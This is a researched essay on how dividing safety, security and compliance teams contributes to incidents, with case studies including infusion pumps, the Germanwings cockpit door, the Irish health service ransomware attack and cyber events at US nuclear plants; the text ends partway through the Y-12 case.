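# How the separation of safety, security and compliance teams contributes to incidents, and who should answer when an AI model is the attack surface

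## What the three functions do, and two kinds of separation

Organisations that run dangerous technology, such as airlines, nuclear power stations, chemical plants and hospitals, employ specialists to prevent harm and usually divide them by the kind of harm. Some deal with accidents, some with attackers, and some with the law. Each group tends to have its own head, data and regulator. Managers face the practical question of whether this division contributes to incidents. Bieder and Pettersen Gould (2020), in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, report that many industries hesitate between keeping safety and security apart and merging them, and that there is little research on how either arrangement works day to day. Companies that build AI models face the same question, since someone who attacks a model can make it do harm that its developer's safety staff work to prevent.

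The *safety function* works to prevent harm from accidents, faults and unintended behaviour. The *security function* works to prevent harm from deliberate attack, theft or sabotage, whether physical or digital. The *compliance function* has to show that the organisation meets laws, licence conditions and standards. All three check the work of *line management*, the people who run the operation or build the product and answer for its output and deadlines.

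These definitions separate safety from security by intent. *Integrated management of safety and security in Seveso sites* (Ylönen, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2022), a study of European plants that hold large quantities of dangerous substances, makes the same distinction. Other scholars go by the direction of the harm, so that safety means a system does not harm its surroundings and security means they do not harm it. Peter Blokland and Genserik Reniers, in a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume, treat security as the part of safety that concerns intended harm. Many languages have one word for both. Defining the two by intent matches how organisations assign work, but a nurse who finds a machine behaving oddly has to act before anyone knows whether a fault or a person caused it.

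### One infusion pump, three offices

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Many newer pumps connect to the hospital's network so that pharmacists can send them updated dose limits. Suppose a hospital in England wants to put these pumps on its wards, under the rules that actually apply there.

The *clinical safety officer* looks for ways the pump could accidentally hurt a patient, such as a battery dying while porters move the patient between wards, a nurse typing 50 instead of 5, or a software fault restarting the pump in the middle of a dose. England has two standards for this work, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* (2026) describes the officer's job as reviewing the risks, making sure someone manages them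 before a system goes live, and signing the system off as safe to use. Much of the officer's information comes from the manufacturer's safety case, which sets out the product's risks and the controls against them. According to NHS guidance on digital regulations, hospitals have the right to request it. They have good reason to, because a manufacturer can transfer responsibility for some controls to the hospital.

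The *information security chief* starts with what an attacker might want, which could be a ransom, patient records elsewhere on the network, or in the worst case a patient's death. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, suggests in its February 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity that manufacturers assume an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay messages on it. On that assumption, the chief wants to know who can install software on the pump, how quickly the manufacturer repairs flaws, and which components from other companies the pump contains. A software bill of materials lists those components.

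The *regulatory affairs office* carries the compliance function, and its first job is to find out which rules apply. Even for this pump, the answer has changed. Until 2018 the clinical safety standards excluded medical devices. NHS England included them in the current version of DCB0160, *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), then asked in a consultation that closed in September 2026 whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. The standards' legal force is also changing. NHS England calls them mandatory, but according to its supporting information for the review, hospitals so far have a duty only to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply, which future versions will probably carry. The change in wording makes no difference to a patient on the pump, but it can determine whether the regulatory affairs office has to treat a missing document as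 a breach.

American law is stricter with manufacturers. According to the FDA, since March 2023 a company applying to market a device that contains software and can connect to the internet has had to submit evidence of the device's cybersecurity. Failing to maintain the processes that keep such a device secure is a prohibited act.

### How the three offices reason

The safety officer and the security chief both say they assess risk, but they do it differently. Suppose the pump's rate control fails once in 100,000 infusions and an independent alarm fails to sound once in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100 million infusions, and a safety officer with good records can defend that figure. But an attacker who can write to the pump's software will silence the alarm and then change the rate. The two failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their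 rates doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

The FDA makes the same point about method. In its view, nobody can work out the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data, so security staff should instead estimate exploitability, or how easily someone could use a weakness. A single successful attack therefore matters more in security than a single failure does in safety. One pump failure in a long series of tests is counted toward a failure rate, but if a hired tester breaks into the pump once, the manufacturer should expect real attackers to get better at the same method over the years the pump stays in use. For these reasons, the FDA recommends separate safety and security assessments, with a method for carrying security risks into the safety assessment.

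Staff in the regulatory affairs office check whether a requirement applies and whether a record shows that the hospital met it, without estimating likelihoods of this kind. They work from certificates, signed assessments and audit findings. The harm they guard against is a breach of a requirement, and the penalty or failed inspection that may follow.

Safety and security staff also differ over sharing information. Safety staff learn from other people's accidents, so they want reports shared widely, while security staff worry about who else will read them. Ylönen and colleagues give an example from nuclear power stations, where safety staff want critical components clearly marked during maintenance shutdowns so that nobody touches them by mistake, and security staff object that the marks would show a saboteur where to go. But security can also require disclosure. The FDA wants manufacturers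 to tell hospitals about a device's communication interfaces, third-party software and known vulnerabilities, because a hospital cannot protect a device against weaknesses it doesn't know about. The disagreement is often about who should receive information and how soon. A compliance office has another concern, because a frank memo about a gap may later serve as evidence of a breach.

Training reinforces all this. David Brooks and Michael Coole, also writing in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume, compared what the two professions expect their members to know and found common ground only at an abstract level. Safety courses cover hazards, health effects and human error, while security courses cover crime, malicious intent and ways to deter, delay and detect an intruder. Brooks and Coole expect the two to drift further apart as each seeks recognition as a profession. Their comparison concerns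 workplace safety and corporate security, largely in Australia, so it applies to a hospital's clinical and computer specialists only by analogy. NHS England's review is more directly relevant. A clinical safety officer must at present be a registered health or care professional, such as a clinician or social worker. Participants in the review's focus groups thought that the standards did not deal adequately with cybersecurity or AI. NHS England later asked what support the officers would need to assure cybersecurity, and its suggested answers included training and access to experts.

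### How the split arose

Nobody seems to have designed the division as a whole. Industries that handled hazardous technology built up safety rules and departments over decades, largely in response to their own accidents. According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, security was mostly about defending the state until the end of the Cold War, and it became a large part of civilian regulation only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the United States, Congress responded with a law that led to the creation of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), while the Federal Aviation Administration kept responsibility for aviation safety. In Europe, two safety authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the French civil aviation authority, have taken on security as well.

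In nuclear power, the separation extended to the literature. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to publish its safety and security reports separately, according to World Nuclear News's *INSAG highlights links between safety and security*. Nuclear power stations had been running for more than half a century by 2010, when the agency issued its first publication on how the two interact, according to its *New Publication: Interfaces and Synergies Between Nuclear Security and Safety*.

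Healthcare acquired its rules piece by piece. England's clinical safety standards date from 2009, and the US law on medical device cybersecurity dates from December 2022. The number of institutions also grew. The British government's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* counts around 40 bodies with a formal role in the quality of care in England, excluding hospitals, those who commission care from them, and the main regulator.

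The law affects whom employers hire. In Australia, according to Brooks and Coole, employers must engage a suitably qualified person to advise on health and safety, but no comparable law governs professional practice in security, apart from a police licence for parts of the industry. Todd La Porte, a political scientist who spent years observing nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and a weapons laboratory, proposes in Bieder and Pettersen Gould's volume that whichever function an organisation sets up first shapes the conditions under which the other has to work. He leaves this for others to test in the field, but it fits the hospital reasonably well, where clinicians were worrying about drug doses long before anyone connected a pump to a network.

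### Independence and division between functions

People who complain about "silos" often confuse two arrangements with different purposes. *Independence* separates a checking function from line management, so that the checkers can object without being overruled by the people they check. *Division between functions* separates the checking functions from one another, so that each has its own head, data, methods and remit.

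If the hospital's clinical safety officer reports to the director who has promised to have the pumps on the wards by April, the officer lacks independence, and the director can dismiss an objection. Having the officer report to someone else would fix that, but it wouldn't get the security chief's findings to the officer, because the division between their teams would remain. The hospital could end the division by putting all three offices into one risk department, but if that department reported to the same director, the director could still overrule it. There is a strong case for independence, and a reformer who merges teams to improve communication can accidentally destroy it.

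| | Checking functions divided | Checking functions joined |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent of line management** | American aviation: the TSA handles security, the Federal Aviation Administration handles safety, and neither answers to an airline | EASA and the French civil aviation authority, which deal with both safety and security from outside the airlines |
| **Under line management** | The invented hospital, if its three offices sit in different departments but all report to the director who must deliver the pumps on time | Operating teams, at one end of the range La Porte describes, whose members do the operating, the safety work and the security work themselves |

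Real organisations seldom fit one cell. At the chemical sites that Ylönen and colleagues studied, companies had joined environment, health, safety and security in one unit, which looks like the right-hand column. But a separate IT unit, sometimes at a headquarters abroad, still handled cybersecurity, and staff often analysed security threats and process safety independently of each other. The evidence comes from 23 interviews in Finland, Italy and the Netherlands, mostly about multinational companies, and the researchers call it indicative. It is still a good reason to check who sees whose analysis and not rely on the organisation chart alone.

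Separating the functions can contribute to an incident in four ways. Protecting against one hazard can create another, as when a login screen that keeps intruders off a drug pump also delays a nurse in an emergency. A hazard can lack an owner, as when the safety officer considers tampering with doses a computer problem and the security chief considers it a clinical one. A warning can fail to reach the people who need it, as when the security team knows of a flaw in the pump but the people who set the doses never hear about it. And managers can mistake compliance for safety, treating complete paperwork as proof that the pump is safe.

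## When one function's protection becomes another's hazard

Suppose the hospital's security chief has a login screen added to the infusion pumps, and the number of unauthorised dose changes falls to zero. The control works by that measure, but the chief's figures don't include the delays to nurses, and the clinical safety officer may have approved the pumps before they had a login. Somebody has to compare the delays with the intrusions, and that person also needs the *decision right*, the stated authority to settle the matter without asking anyone else, because the login will stay as it is if nobody has that authority.

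In general, one function finds a threat, adds a control and judges it by the function's own measure, and nobody with authority weighs the new hazard the control creates. The best-documented case comes from aviation, though it only partly fits the last step.

### The cockpit door on Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2016) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, the co-pilot crashed the aircraft deliberately to kill himself while he was alone in the cockpit. The captain was outside and couldn't open the door.

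The door was a security control. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, international rules came to require large passenger aircraft to have a cockpit door that resists gunfire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from their seat. On this A320, a person in the cabin requested entry by typing a code on a keypad, and the pilots could see who it was on a camera screen. The response to the request depended on a switch between the pilots' seats.

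| Person outside | Pilot inside | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Types the normal code | Holds the switch at "unlock" | The door unlocks |
| Types the normal code | Does nothing | The door stays locked |
| Types the emergency code | Does nothing for 15 seconds | The door unlocks for 5 seconds |
| Types either code | Moves the switch to "lock" | The door stays locked and the keypad stops working for 5 minutes, which the pilot can renew |

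The emergency code exists in case the pilots pass out. The "lock" position overrides it because a hijacker could force the code out of a flight attendant. The arrangement deals with both dangers as long as any pilot who is awake can be trusted.

About half a minute after the captain went out, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100, the lowest figure it accepts. Just over three and a half minutes later, about six and a half minutes before impact, the cockpit buzzer sounded for one second. The BEA takes this to be the captain typing the normal code. The cockpit voice recorder picked up no emergency signal afterwards, which would fit a disabled keypad. But the investigators could not identify the sound of the switch that disables the keypad, so nobody knows when the co-pilot used it. People outside called four times on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the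 door violently, but it held, as its specification required.

After the 2001 attacks, the US Secretary of Transportation set up a team that included aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants. The team judged the safety risks of stronger cockpit doors to be small compared with the risk of another intrusion, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed. Regulators later refined the rules to cover sudden loss of cabin pressure, incapacitated pilots, access after a crash and faulty locks. But the BEA found that nobody had fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, either at the start or during the refinements.

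The investigators searched databases back to 1980 and found 12 earlier accidents and incidents in which a crew member acted deliberately, may have done so, or endangered the flight because of a mental disorder. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately flew his aircraft into the ground, killing 44 people. In 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 crashed into the Atlantic with 217 people on board after a relief co-pilot, left alone in the cockpit, put it into a dive for reasons investigators never established.

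The closest precedent for the Germanwings crash happened after reinforced cockpit doors were introduced. In November 2013, the co-pilot of LAM Mozambique flight 470 left the cockpit to use the toilet. While the captain was alone at the controls, the autopilot was set to a lower altitude three times, and the aircraft flew into the ground in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board. The recorder captured repeated knocking and calls from outside the cockpit. In December 2013, 15 months before the Germanwings crash, Mozambican officials said publicly that the captain appeared to have crashed the plane on purpose. European regulators did not advise airlines against leaving a pilot alone in the cockpit until after the Germanwings crash.

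Separate departments are hard to blame for the original decision, since pilots, designers and a safety regulator all took part in it. They left a hazard off the list, and a merged department could have done the same. The separation may have mattered more after LAM 470, if the people responsible for doors saw that crash as a problem for doctors to solve, but this is conjecture.

### Medical confidentiality

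The co-pilot's doctors knew he was ill, but his employer, Germanwings, did not. He had recovered from severe depression in 2009, and since then his medical certificate had carried a condition that it would become invalid if the depression returned. In December 2014 he began to consult doctors about his sleep and eyesight. On 10 March 2015 one of them referred him for psychiatric hospital treatment because of possible psychosis. Two days later the same doctor gave him a 19-day sick note that covered the day of the crash, but Germanwings never received it.

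None of the doctors alerted the airline or the authorities. In Germany, a doctor who unlawfully disclosed a patient's secret could go to prison for up to a year. A general provision of the criminal code allowed disclosure to avert an imminent danger, but there were no guidelines on whether a sick pilot counted as one. The BEA surveyed practice in different countries and found that doctors facing such undefined terms report a patient only when the threat is unmistakable. They fear lawsuits and the loss of their right to practise, and they want to keep their patients' trust. Canada, Israel and Norway avoid some of this uncertainty by requiring doctors to report.

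German privacy law also divided the aviation regulator's staff. In July 2014 EASA inspectors found that data protection rules were interfering with the supervision of the doctors who examine pilots. Germany changed its rules that December, and from then on the regulator's medical department received examination reports without names while its licensing department received certificates with names. Neither department could match the reports to the certificates. This did not contribute to the crash, because the co-pilot's last examination took place before his symptoms returned, but it shows that a privacy control can go a long way before anyone considers its effect on safety.

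Confidentiality protects patients and also improves safety, because pilots who trust their doctors are more likely to seek treatment. The BEA focused more on the assumption that a pilot who becomes unfit will report it himself. This co-pilot had strong reasons not to, since losing his licence would have ended his income, and his only insurance against that was a single payment of about €59,000, roughly the cost of his training. His illness may also have impaired the judgement he needed to report himself.

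The investigators recommended clear rules requiring doctors to report patients whose health is very likely to endanger the public. They also asked for measures to soften the financial effects of losing a licence, for peer support, and for a way for some pilots to fly while taking antidepressants under supervision. They warned that adopting only some of these measures could be counterproductive. Some depressed pilots already refused medication because taking it would ground them. A duty to report, on its own, could become another control that creates a hazard, by leading more of them to avoid doctors altogether.

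### Two people in the cockpit

Within three days of the crash, EASA issued a non-binding recommendation that airlines reassess the risks of a pilot leaving the cockpit, and that they either keep at least two authorised people there at all times or take equivalent measures. In practice, a flight attendant would stand in while one pilot was out. The attendant could open the door in an emergency, and the BEA thought that another person's presence might break the narrow pattern of thinking that often accompanies a suicidal state.

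But the advice also meant letting another person into the cockpit, which the door was there to prevent. An EASA task force considered this in summer 2015. Airlines in many countries had followed the practice for years, and EASA knew of no incident it had caused. The task force recommended keeping the advice, training the crew who stood in, and reviewing the benefits after a year. Some airlines added security screening for those crew members and excluded temporary staff.

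In 2016, EASA began letting each airline decide from its own risk assessment whether to keep the second person in the cockpit. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it did not make flying safer, and that changing places with a flight attendant kept the cockpit door open more often and for longer. This time people did weigh one hazard against the other, but they had very few incidents of either kind to compare.

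The BEA did not recommend changing the door itself. It considered fingerprint readers, a key that a pilot would carry out of the cockpit, and moving the door back so that the toilet would be on the pilots' side. It concluded that each idea would weaken security or add cost with little or no security benefit, and that an attack from the cabin remained a greater threat than a repeat of this crash.

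That judgement may well be right, but nobody can check it by counting lives lost and saved. The LAM 470 and Germanwings crashes together killed 183 people, each while someone was trying to get back into the cockpit. The attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000, so a door that prevented even one attack on that scale would have saved far more lives than the two crashes took. But hijackers deterred by the door leave no record, and better airport screening and passengers who now expect to fight back may also have prevented attacks.

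An open door might not have saved the Germanwings passengers. The EgyptAir captain did get back into his cockpit in 1999, but while he struggled to raise the nose, the relief co-pilot kept pushing it down. A locked door can also keep a dangerous pilot out. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight to Las Vegas and left the cockpit. The first officer had an off-duty captain brought in to help. The locked door kept the sick captain out when he tried to enter his code, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas.

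### Hospitals after a data breach

Hospitals, unlike aviation, provide enough cases for statistical analysis. In *Data breach remediation efforts and their implications for hospital quality*, Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) examined whether American hospitals gave worse care after a data breach. They combined the federal government's list of reported breaches with public data on hospital quality for 2012 to 2016, covering 3,025 hospitals and 14,297 hospital-years (one hospital observed for one year). According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cybersecurity enhancements linked to uptick in 30 day mortality rates study finds*, 311 of the hospitals had suffered a breach.

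The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in care at the breached hospitals with the change at the others. Any improvement common to both groups cancels out, and the remaining difference is the estimated effect of the breach and the response to it. The estimate is valid only if care at the breached hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend as at the rest.

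The researchers measured the time between a patient's arrival and an electrocardiogram, the test that shows whether someone with chest pain is having a heart attack, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days. In the three years after a breach, the wait grew by as much as 2.7 minutes and the death rate by as much as 0.36 percentage points, according to TMLT's *Study shows increased cyber security can affect patient outcomes*. HIPAA Journal quotes the researchers' range for the rise in deaths as 0.23 to 0.36 points, when better treatment was cutting the rate by about 0.4 points a year. The rise amounts to roughly one extra death for every 280 to 430 heart attack patients.

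The study's title attributes the delay to measures that hospitals took in response to breaches. A doctor who has to log in again or reset a password before ordering a test takes longer to order it. The timing gives this explanation some support. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a delay of up to two minutes could persist three to four years after the breach, when the immediate disruption should have passed.

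Still, the two databases record breaches and outcomes, but not which hospitals introduced stricter logins. An earlier working paper, *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?* (Choi and Johnson, 2019), offered other explanations: a breach may disrupt care that depends on computers, or its cost may take money away from patients. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* also explains that the federal categories of breach include theft, loss and improper disposal of records as well as hacking. A hospital that loses a box of paper files has no obvious reason to change how its emergency doctors log in.

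A later study, *Impacts of Hospital Data Breach on Healthcare Quality* (2025), used almost 1.3 million patient records from Florida between 2013 and 2017 and found that care improved after a breach. Emergency department patients waited about half an hour less to be admitted, and the in-hospital death rate among heart attack patients fell by one percentage point. The proposed explanation is that breached hospitals bought better computer systems. But the patients came from only 12 hospitals, and a breach happens to a whole hospital, so the study is smaller than its number of patients makes it look. It also measured the wait for admission, not for an electrocardiogram, and counted only deaths in hospital. The national study covers far more hospitals and measures the step that a slow login would most plausibly delay, so it deserves more weight on this question. Still, because the two studies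 conflict, the claim that security measures after breaches kill patients remains a hypothesis.

For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations* (2015), Ross Koppel, Sean Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security and computing specialists. They found dozens of ways that staff got around login controls. Staff wrote passwords on notes stuck to equipment. Some put polystyrene cups over sensors that logged people out when they stepped away. One medical team expected its most junior member to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard so that no session would time out.

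These clinicians were trying to treat patients, and from their point of view the workaround was often the safer choice, but it also defeated the security control. A security department that counts how many computers have automatic logout would report full coverage on a ward where every sensor has a cup over it, so its count can miss both the delay to patients and the loss of security. Interviews and observation show that clinicians deal with the problems caused by a control whose designers may never see it in use, but they cannot establish how often workarounds occur across hospitals or how many patients a slow login has harmed.

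### Barriers at nuclear power stations

Nuclear power has the most explicit list of such conflicts. *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24), a 2010 report by an IAEA advisory group of nuclear safety experts, describes how barriers that slow attackers can also slow the people who deal with an accident. A barrier might keep firefighters out or block an evacuation route. During an attack, guards might bar operators from a room they need to enter to keep the reactor safe. If guards have prepared firing positions, critical safety equipment could be in their line of fire. Heavy protective structures may make routine inspection and maintenance harder.

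Safety measures can also weaken security. An exit that lets workers escape quickly from radiation may give an attacker a way in, and cutting the power to an area for maintenance can switch off its surveillance cameras. The IAEA group advises safety and security specialists to resolve such conflicts together by choosing the solution that leaves the lowest overall risk to the public.

The group presents all of these examples as things that can or might happen, and it names no power station where a security barrier delayed an operator, trapped a worker or made an accident worse. They are much weaker evidence than the Germanwings crash, or even the disputed hospital figures. They show that experienced people consider the conflict realistic, but not how often it occurs.

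Nine years later, *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), from WENRA, an association of nuclear regulators in western Europe, applied the question to individual components. If an electric lock opens when its power fails, an attacker can get in by cutting the power, but if it stays shut, an operator may not be able to reach the equipment behind it. WENRA advises that security equipment should fail in the secure state where this does not affect nuclear safety. The designers of the A320's cockpit door chose the opposite default, so it unlocks when its system loses power.

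The regulators' task force reviewed reports of real events before writing its guidance, including those rated 2 or higher on the international scale of nuclear incidents, but it gave its advice on access and escape in general terms. Outsiders can infer little from the shortage of published cases, because nuclear operators usually share security incidents only with people who need to know. A report of a barrier that delayed an operator might have reached few safety specialists elsewhere.

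## When a hazard falls between remits and has no owner

The department that chose a security barrier at a nuclear power station could change it. Other hazards have no such department, because they arise from a connection between two systems that different people look after.

This could easily happen with the infusion pump. The pump warns nurses who enter a dose outside the limits that pharmacists have sent it through a server. The clinical safety officer tests the pump assuming that it holds the limits the pharmacists approved. The security chief protects the server and assumes that the pump would reject limits that made no medical sense. Nobody has checked either assumption. If a fault or an intruder causes the server to send a limit with a misplaced decimal point, the pump may accept it, even though neither the officer nor the chief has neglected an assigned task.

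Someone may know about a hazard between remits without owning it. An owner is responsible for watching the connection and has the authority to change it or cut it off. Without an owner, the people at each end can keep assuming that the people at the other end are dealing with the hazard.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services through some 4,000 locations and 54 acute hospitals. It runs some of the hospitals itself, while voluntary organisations run others as separate legal entities, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). The HSE and these organisations shared a National Healthcare Network, managed by the office of the HSE's chief information officer. The network was mostly "flat", with few internal divisions, so that staff could easily reach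 the applications they needed. This also made it easy for an intruder who got in at one hospital to move around the network.

In May 2021 criminals spread through this network and encrypted the health service's data with a program called Conti. They demanded a ransom to restore access and not publish the data they had stolen, but the HSE and the Irish government refused to pay. The HSE's board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which reconstructs the eight weeks before the encryption.

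| Date in 2021 | What the attackers did | What happened on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 16–18 March | Sent an email with a malicious spreadsheet and infected one HSE workstation | A member of staff opened the spreadsheet on a machine whose antivirus software had gone more than a year without an update |
| 7 May | Broke into the HSE's servers for the first time | No recorded response |
| 8–12 May | Broke into six voluntary hospitals and one HSE hospital | On 10 May one hospital found malicious activity on a server that controls logins |
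| 12–13 May | Browsed folders and opened files on HSE systems | A hospital alerted the chief information officer's office, and the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security operations team about threats that nobody had dealt with |
| 14 May, 1 a.m. | Ran the ransomware | At 2.50 a.m. hospitals began reporting encrypted systems, and the HSE went on to switch off all its IT |

None of the warnings before 14 May led the HSE to open an investigation. The hospital that alerted the HSE on 12 May (Beaumont, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General's timeline) blocked an attack on its own network the next day, as did the Department of Health. But neither managed the network they shared with everyone else.

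PwC found that the HSE had no "single responsible owner for cybersecurity" among its senior executives or managers, which PwC called highly unusual for an organisation of that size. The HSE had employed only an interim chief information officer since the end of 2018, and this officer had little practical authority over the other organisations on the network, which made many of their own IT decisions. Nobody had set minimum security rules for connecting to the network, so each hospital depended on other hospitals' precautions, which it could neither inspect nor demand.

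The HSE's leaders knew about the danger. Cybersecurity entered the corporate risk register as a high risk in early 2019, and by the time of the attack the register listed the likelihood of a major incident as 75%. A board committee discussed the risk with management in September 2020, and managers revised their plan. Many of the plan's actions were not due until after the attack, and those already finished had made no material difference to the risk. The board never got a full account of how exposed the HSE was, which PwC linked to the lack of a senior specialist who could have explained it.

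Clinical planning had a similar gap. Managers of clinical services were responsible for keeping them running, and some had planned for computer failures. The four maternity hospitals that used a shared electronic record system had plans for a short outage, such as an upgrade or a data centre fault. But the HSE's continuity plans did not cover losing every system for weeks. That omission makes sense if clinical managers expected the IT staff to restore systems quickly. The IT staff had no list of which clinical systems to restore first.

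On the morning of the attack, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals announced they were cancelling at least some services. Emergency care continued. Some cancer patients were partway through radiotherapy when their hospitals lost the treatment plans, and they needed new scans before treatment could safely continue. Laboratory staff worked from handwritten forms. One surgeon rang a family doctor to locate a patient for an operation the patient had already had.

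The attackers released a decryption key on 20 May, for reasons PwC does not explain, but the HSE did not recover all its servers until late September. The attack had affected more than 80% of its computer systems, according to The Stack, a technology news site. PwC found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with medical devices. It could not say how much harm patients suffered, because hospitals had a backlog of paper records and the effects of the attack were hard to separate from those of COVID-19 and staff shortages.

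It is hard to judge how far the lack of an owner contributed. The HSE also had more than 30,000 computers running Windows 7, which Microsoft no longer supported, and a single antivirus product that nobody monitored properly. About 15 people, two of them students, worked on cybersecurity for a health service with more than 70,000 devices, and PwC thought they lacked the expertise for the job. The antivirus supplier's email of 13 May did reach the security operations team, so that warning went to the right function. An executive responsible for the problem since 2019 might have built a stronger team, but one appointed a month before the attack would have had the same five people in security operations. PwC's review cannot separate the effect of weak ownership from that of low spending, because its remit excluded judging whether the HSE had spent enough.

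PwC recommended minimum security rules for every organisation on the network and a chief information security officer to lead the work. The security officer would report to a new chief technology officer, who would also run the HSE's technology services. This gives the hazard an owner but limits the owner's independence, since the security officer would be checking systems that the technology officer has to deliver. PwC also wanted the security officer to have access to the HSE's executive team, which would give the officer another way to raise objections.

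### Two links into nuclear power stations

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer spread across the internet by sending copies of itself to random addresses. It infected machines running Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database program if their owners had not installed a patch that Microsoft had issued six months earlier. FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse nuclear power station in Ohio, had a firewall on its corporate network that blocked this kind of traffic.

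The Slammer worm got in through a consultant's data line, according to a notice the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent to other operators (NRC, 2003). The consultant supplied software that ran on a FirstEnergy server, and used a line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's firm, travelled down the line to FirstEnergy's corporate network, and spread from there to the plant's network. The traffic it generated stopped the plant's computers from communicating. Operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, which helps them monitor the reactor's condition, for 4 hours and 50 minutes, and another monitoring computer for just over 6 hours.

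The public was in little danger. The reactor held no fuel at the time, because FirstEnergy had shut it in 2002 after workers found a hole in the reactor head. The worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the plant, and the display had an analogue backup, according to HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003). Congressman Edward Markey (2003) nevertheless wrote to the NRC's chairman to ask what would have happened if the reactor had been fuelled, and pointed out that the display existed because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

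FirstEnergy's IT staff looked after the corporate network and its firewall, while computer engineers at the plant looked after the plant's systems. The consultant used the line between the firm and FirstEnergy. In February 2002 an NRC security order had warned operators about outside connections that bypass their protections. FirstEnergy's IT staff dealt with the order but did not tell the plant's engineers what they had done. According to HITB, people at the plant believed that a firewall protected their network.

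Markey accused the IT staff of falsely claiming to have fixed the problem. The NRC did not make that accusation in its account, which also doesn't give the date when the consultant's line was installed. The line may have been added after the IT staff had finished their checks. In that case, the weakness was that someone could add a connection without anyone repeating the checks. In response, FirstEnergy required its network staff to document every external connection, which fits either version and suggests that they had no complete list before.

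Ownership of the line was only part of the problem, because the plant's engineers also did not know about Microsoft's patch. Installing it on their server would have stopped the worm from infecting that server through any line. Keeping the plant's software up to date was more plausibly a task that one team neglected than a hazard that fell between two. FirstEnergy later set up a process for the engineers to review and install such patches, and put a firewall between the corporate and plant networks.

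The NRC told Markey that FirstEnergy had broken none of its requirements, so the compliance function had nothing to report. The NRC took seven months to warn other operators, and told CBS News that FirstEnergy had only recently acknowledged the disruption. According to NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry template, later American rules require every nuclear operator to have a cybersecurity plan covering safety, security and emergency systems, and any supporting equipment whose failure would harm them. That wording would cover the safety display and probably the network it relied on. But the NRC still divides its own work. According to a report in its library, it treats safety as a matter for licensing and cybersecurity as a matter for oversight, which may cause difficulties when an operator upgrades a working reactor's digital controls.

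A link between two networks caused a shutdown at the Hatch nuclear power station in Georgia without any attacker. *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008) describes how, on 7 March 2008, an engineer updated software on a business computer that collected data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to synchronise the data on the two machines. When the business computer restarted, it reset the data on the control system. The missing data registered as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, so the plant's safety systems shut down unit 2, which stayed off for 48 hours.

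The engineer worked for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology. The NRC's *Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant* (2007) lists the licence holder as the Southern Nuclear Operating Company, which therefore answered to the regulator for the control system. A Southern Company spokeswoman told Krebs that technicians knew the two networks could communicate in both directions, but the engineer did not know the update would synchronise them. Staff looking for cyber vulnerabilities had found the connection but not yet corrected it. After the shutdown, engineers physically disconnected the servers.

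Somebody at Hatch had found the link, apparently while looking for ways an attacker could get in, whereas the people who needed to know about the line at Davis-Besse may never have heard of it. Joe Weiss, a consultant on industrial control systems, told Krebs that IT specialists take "cyber" to mean attacks, although most cyber incidents in control systems are unintentional. If security staff treat a connection only as a possible route for intruders, they may queue it for repair while colleagues keep installing software at either end. That may have happened at Hatch, but the company did not say who was supposed to close the link or by when.

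The spokeswoman said the shutdown worked as designed and never endangered the plant. Weiss agreed that the plant did what it should, but objected that every automatic shutdown relies on safety systems that could fail. The NRC's *Hatch 2 3Q/2008 Plant Inspection Findings* (2008) lists no finding about the software update. Its absence is weak evidence about who was at fault, because the regulator withholds some security findings from the public.

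### Guards and cameras at a nuclear weapons site

Y-12, in Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The gap in responsibility there was within security, between two contractors, so the case offers little evidence about how safety and security staff work together. It is still the clearest example of a formal arrangement dividing responsibility for one hazard.

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They were an 82-year-old nun, a gardener and a house painter, according to SEJ (2012), which summarises a Washington Post report. They splattered blood on the building and hammered on its wall.

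The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of the site, had signed separate contracts for guards and for equipment. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that this had produced "bifurcated lines" of accountability. The company that managed the site maintained and tested the cameras and sensors, while another company employed and trained the guards.

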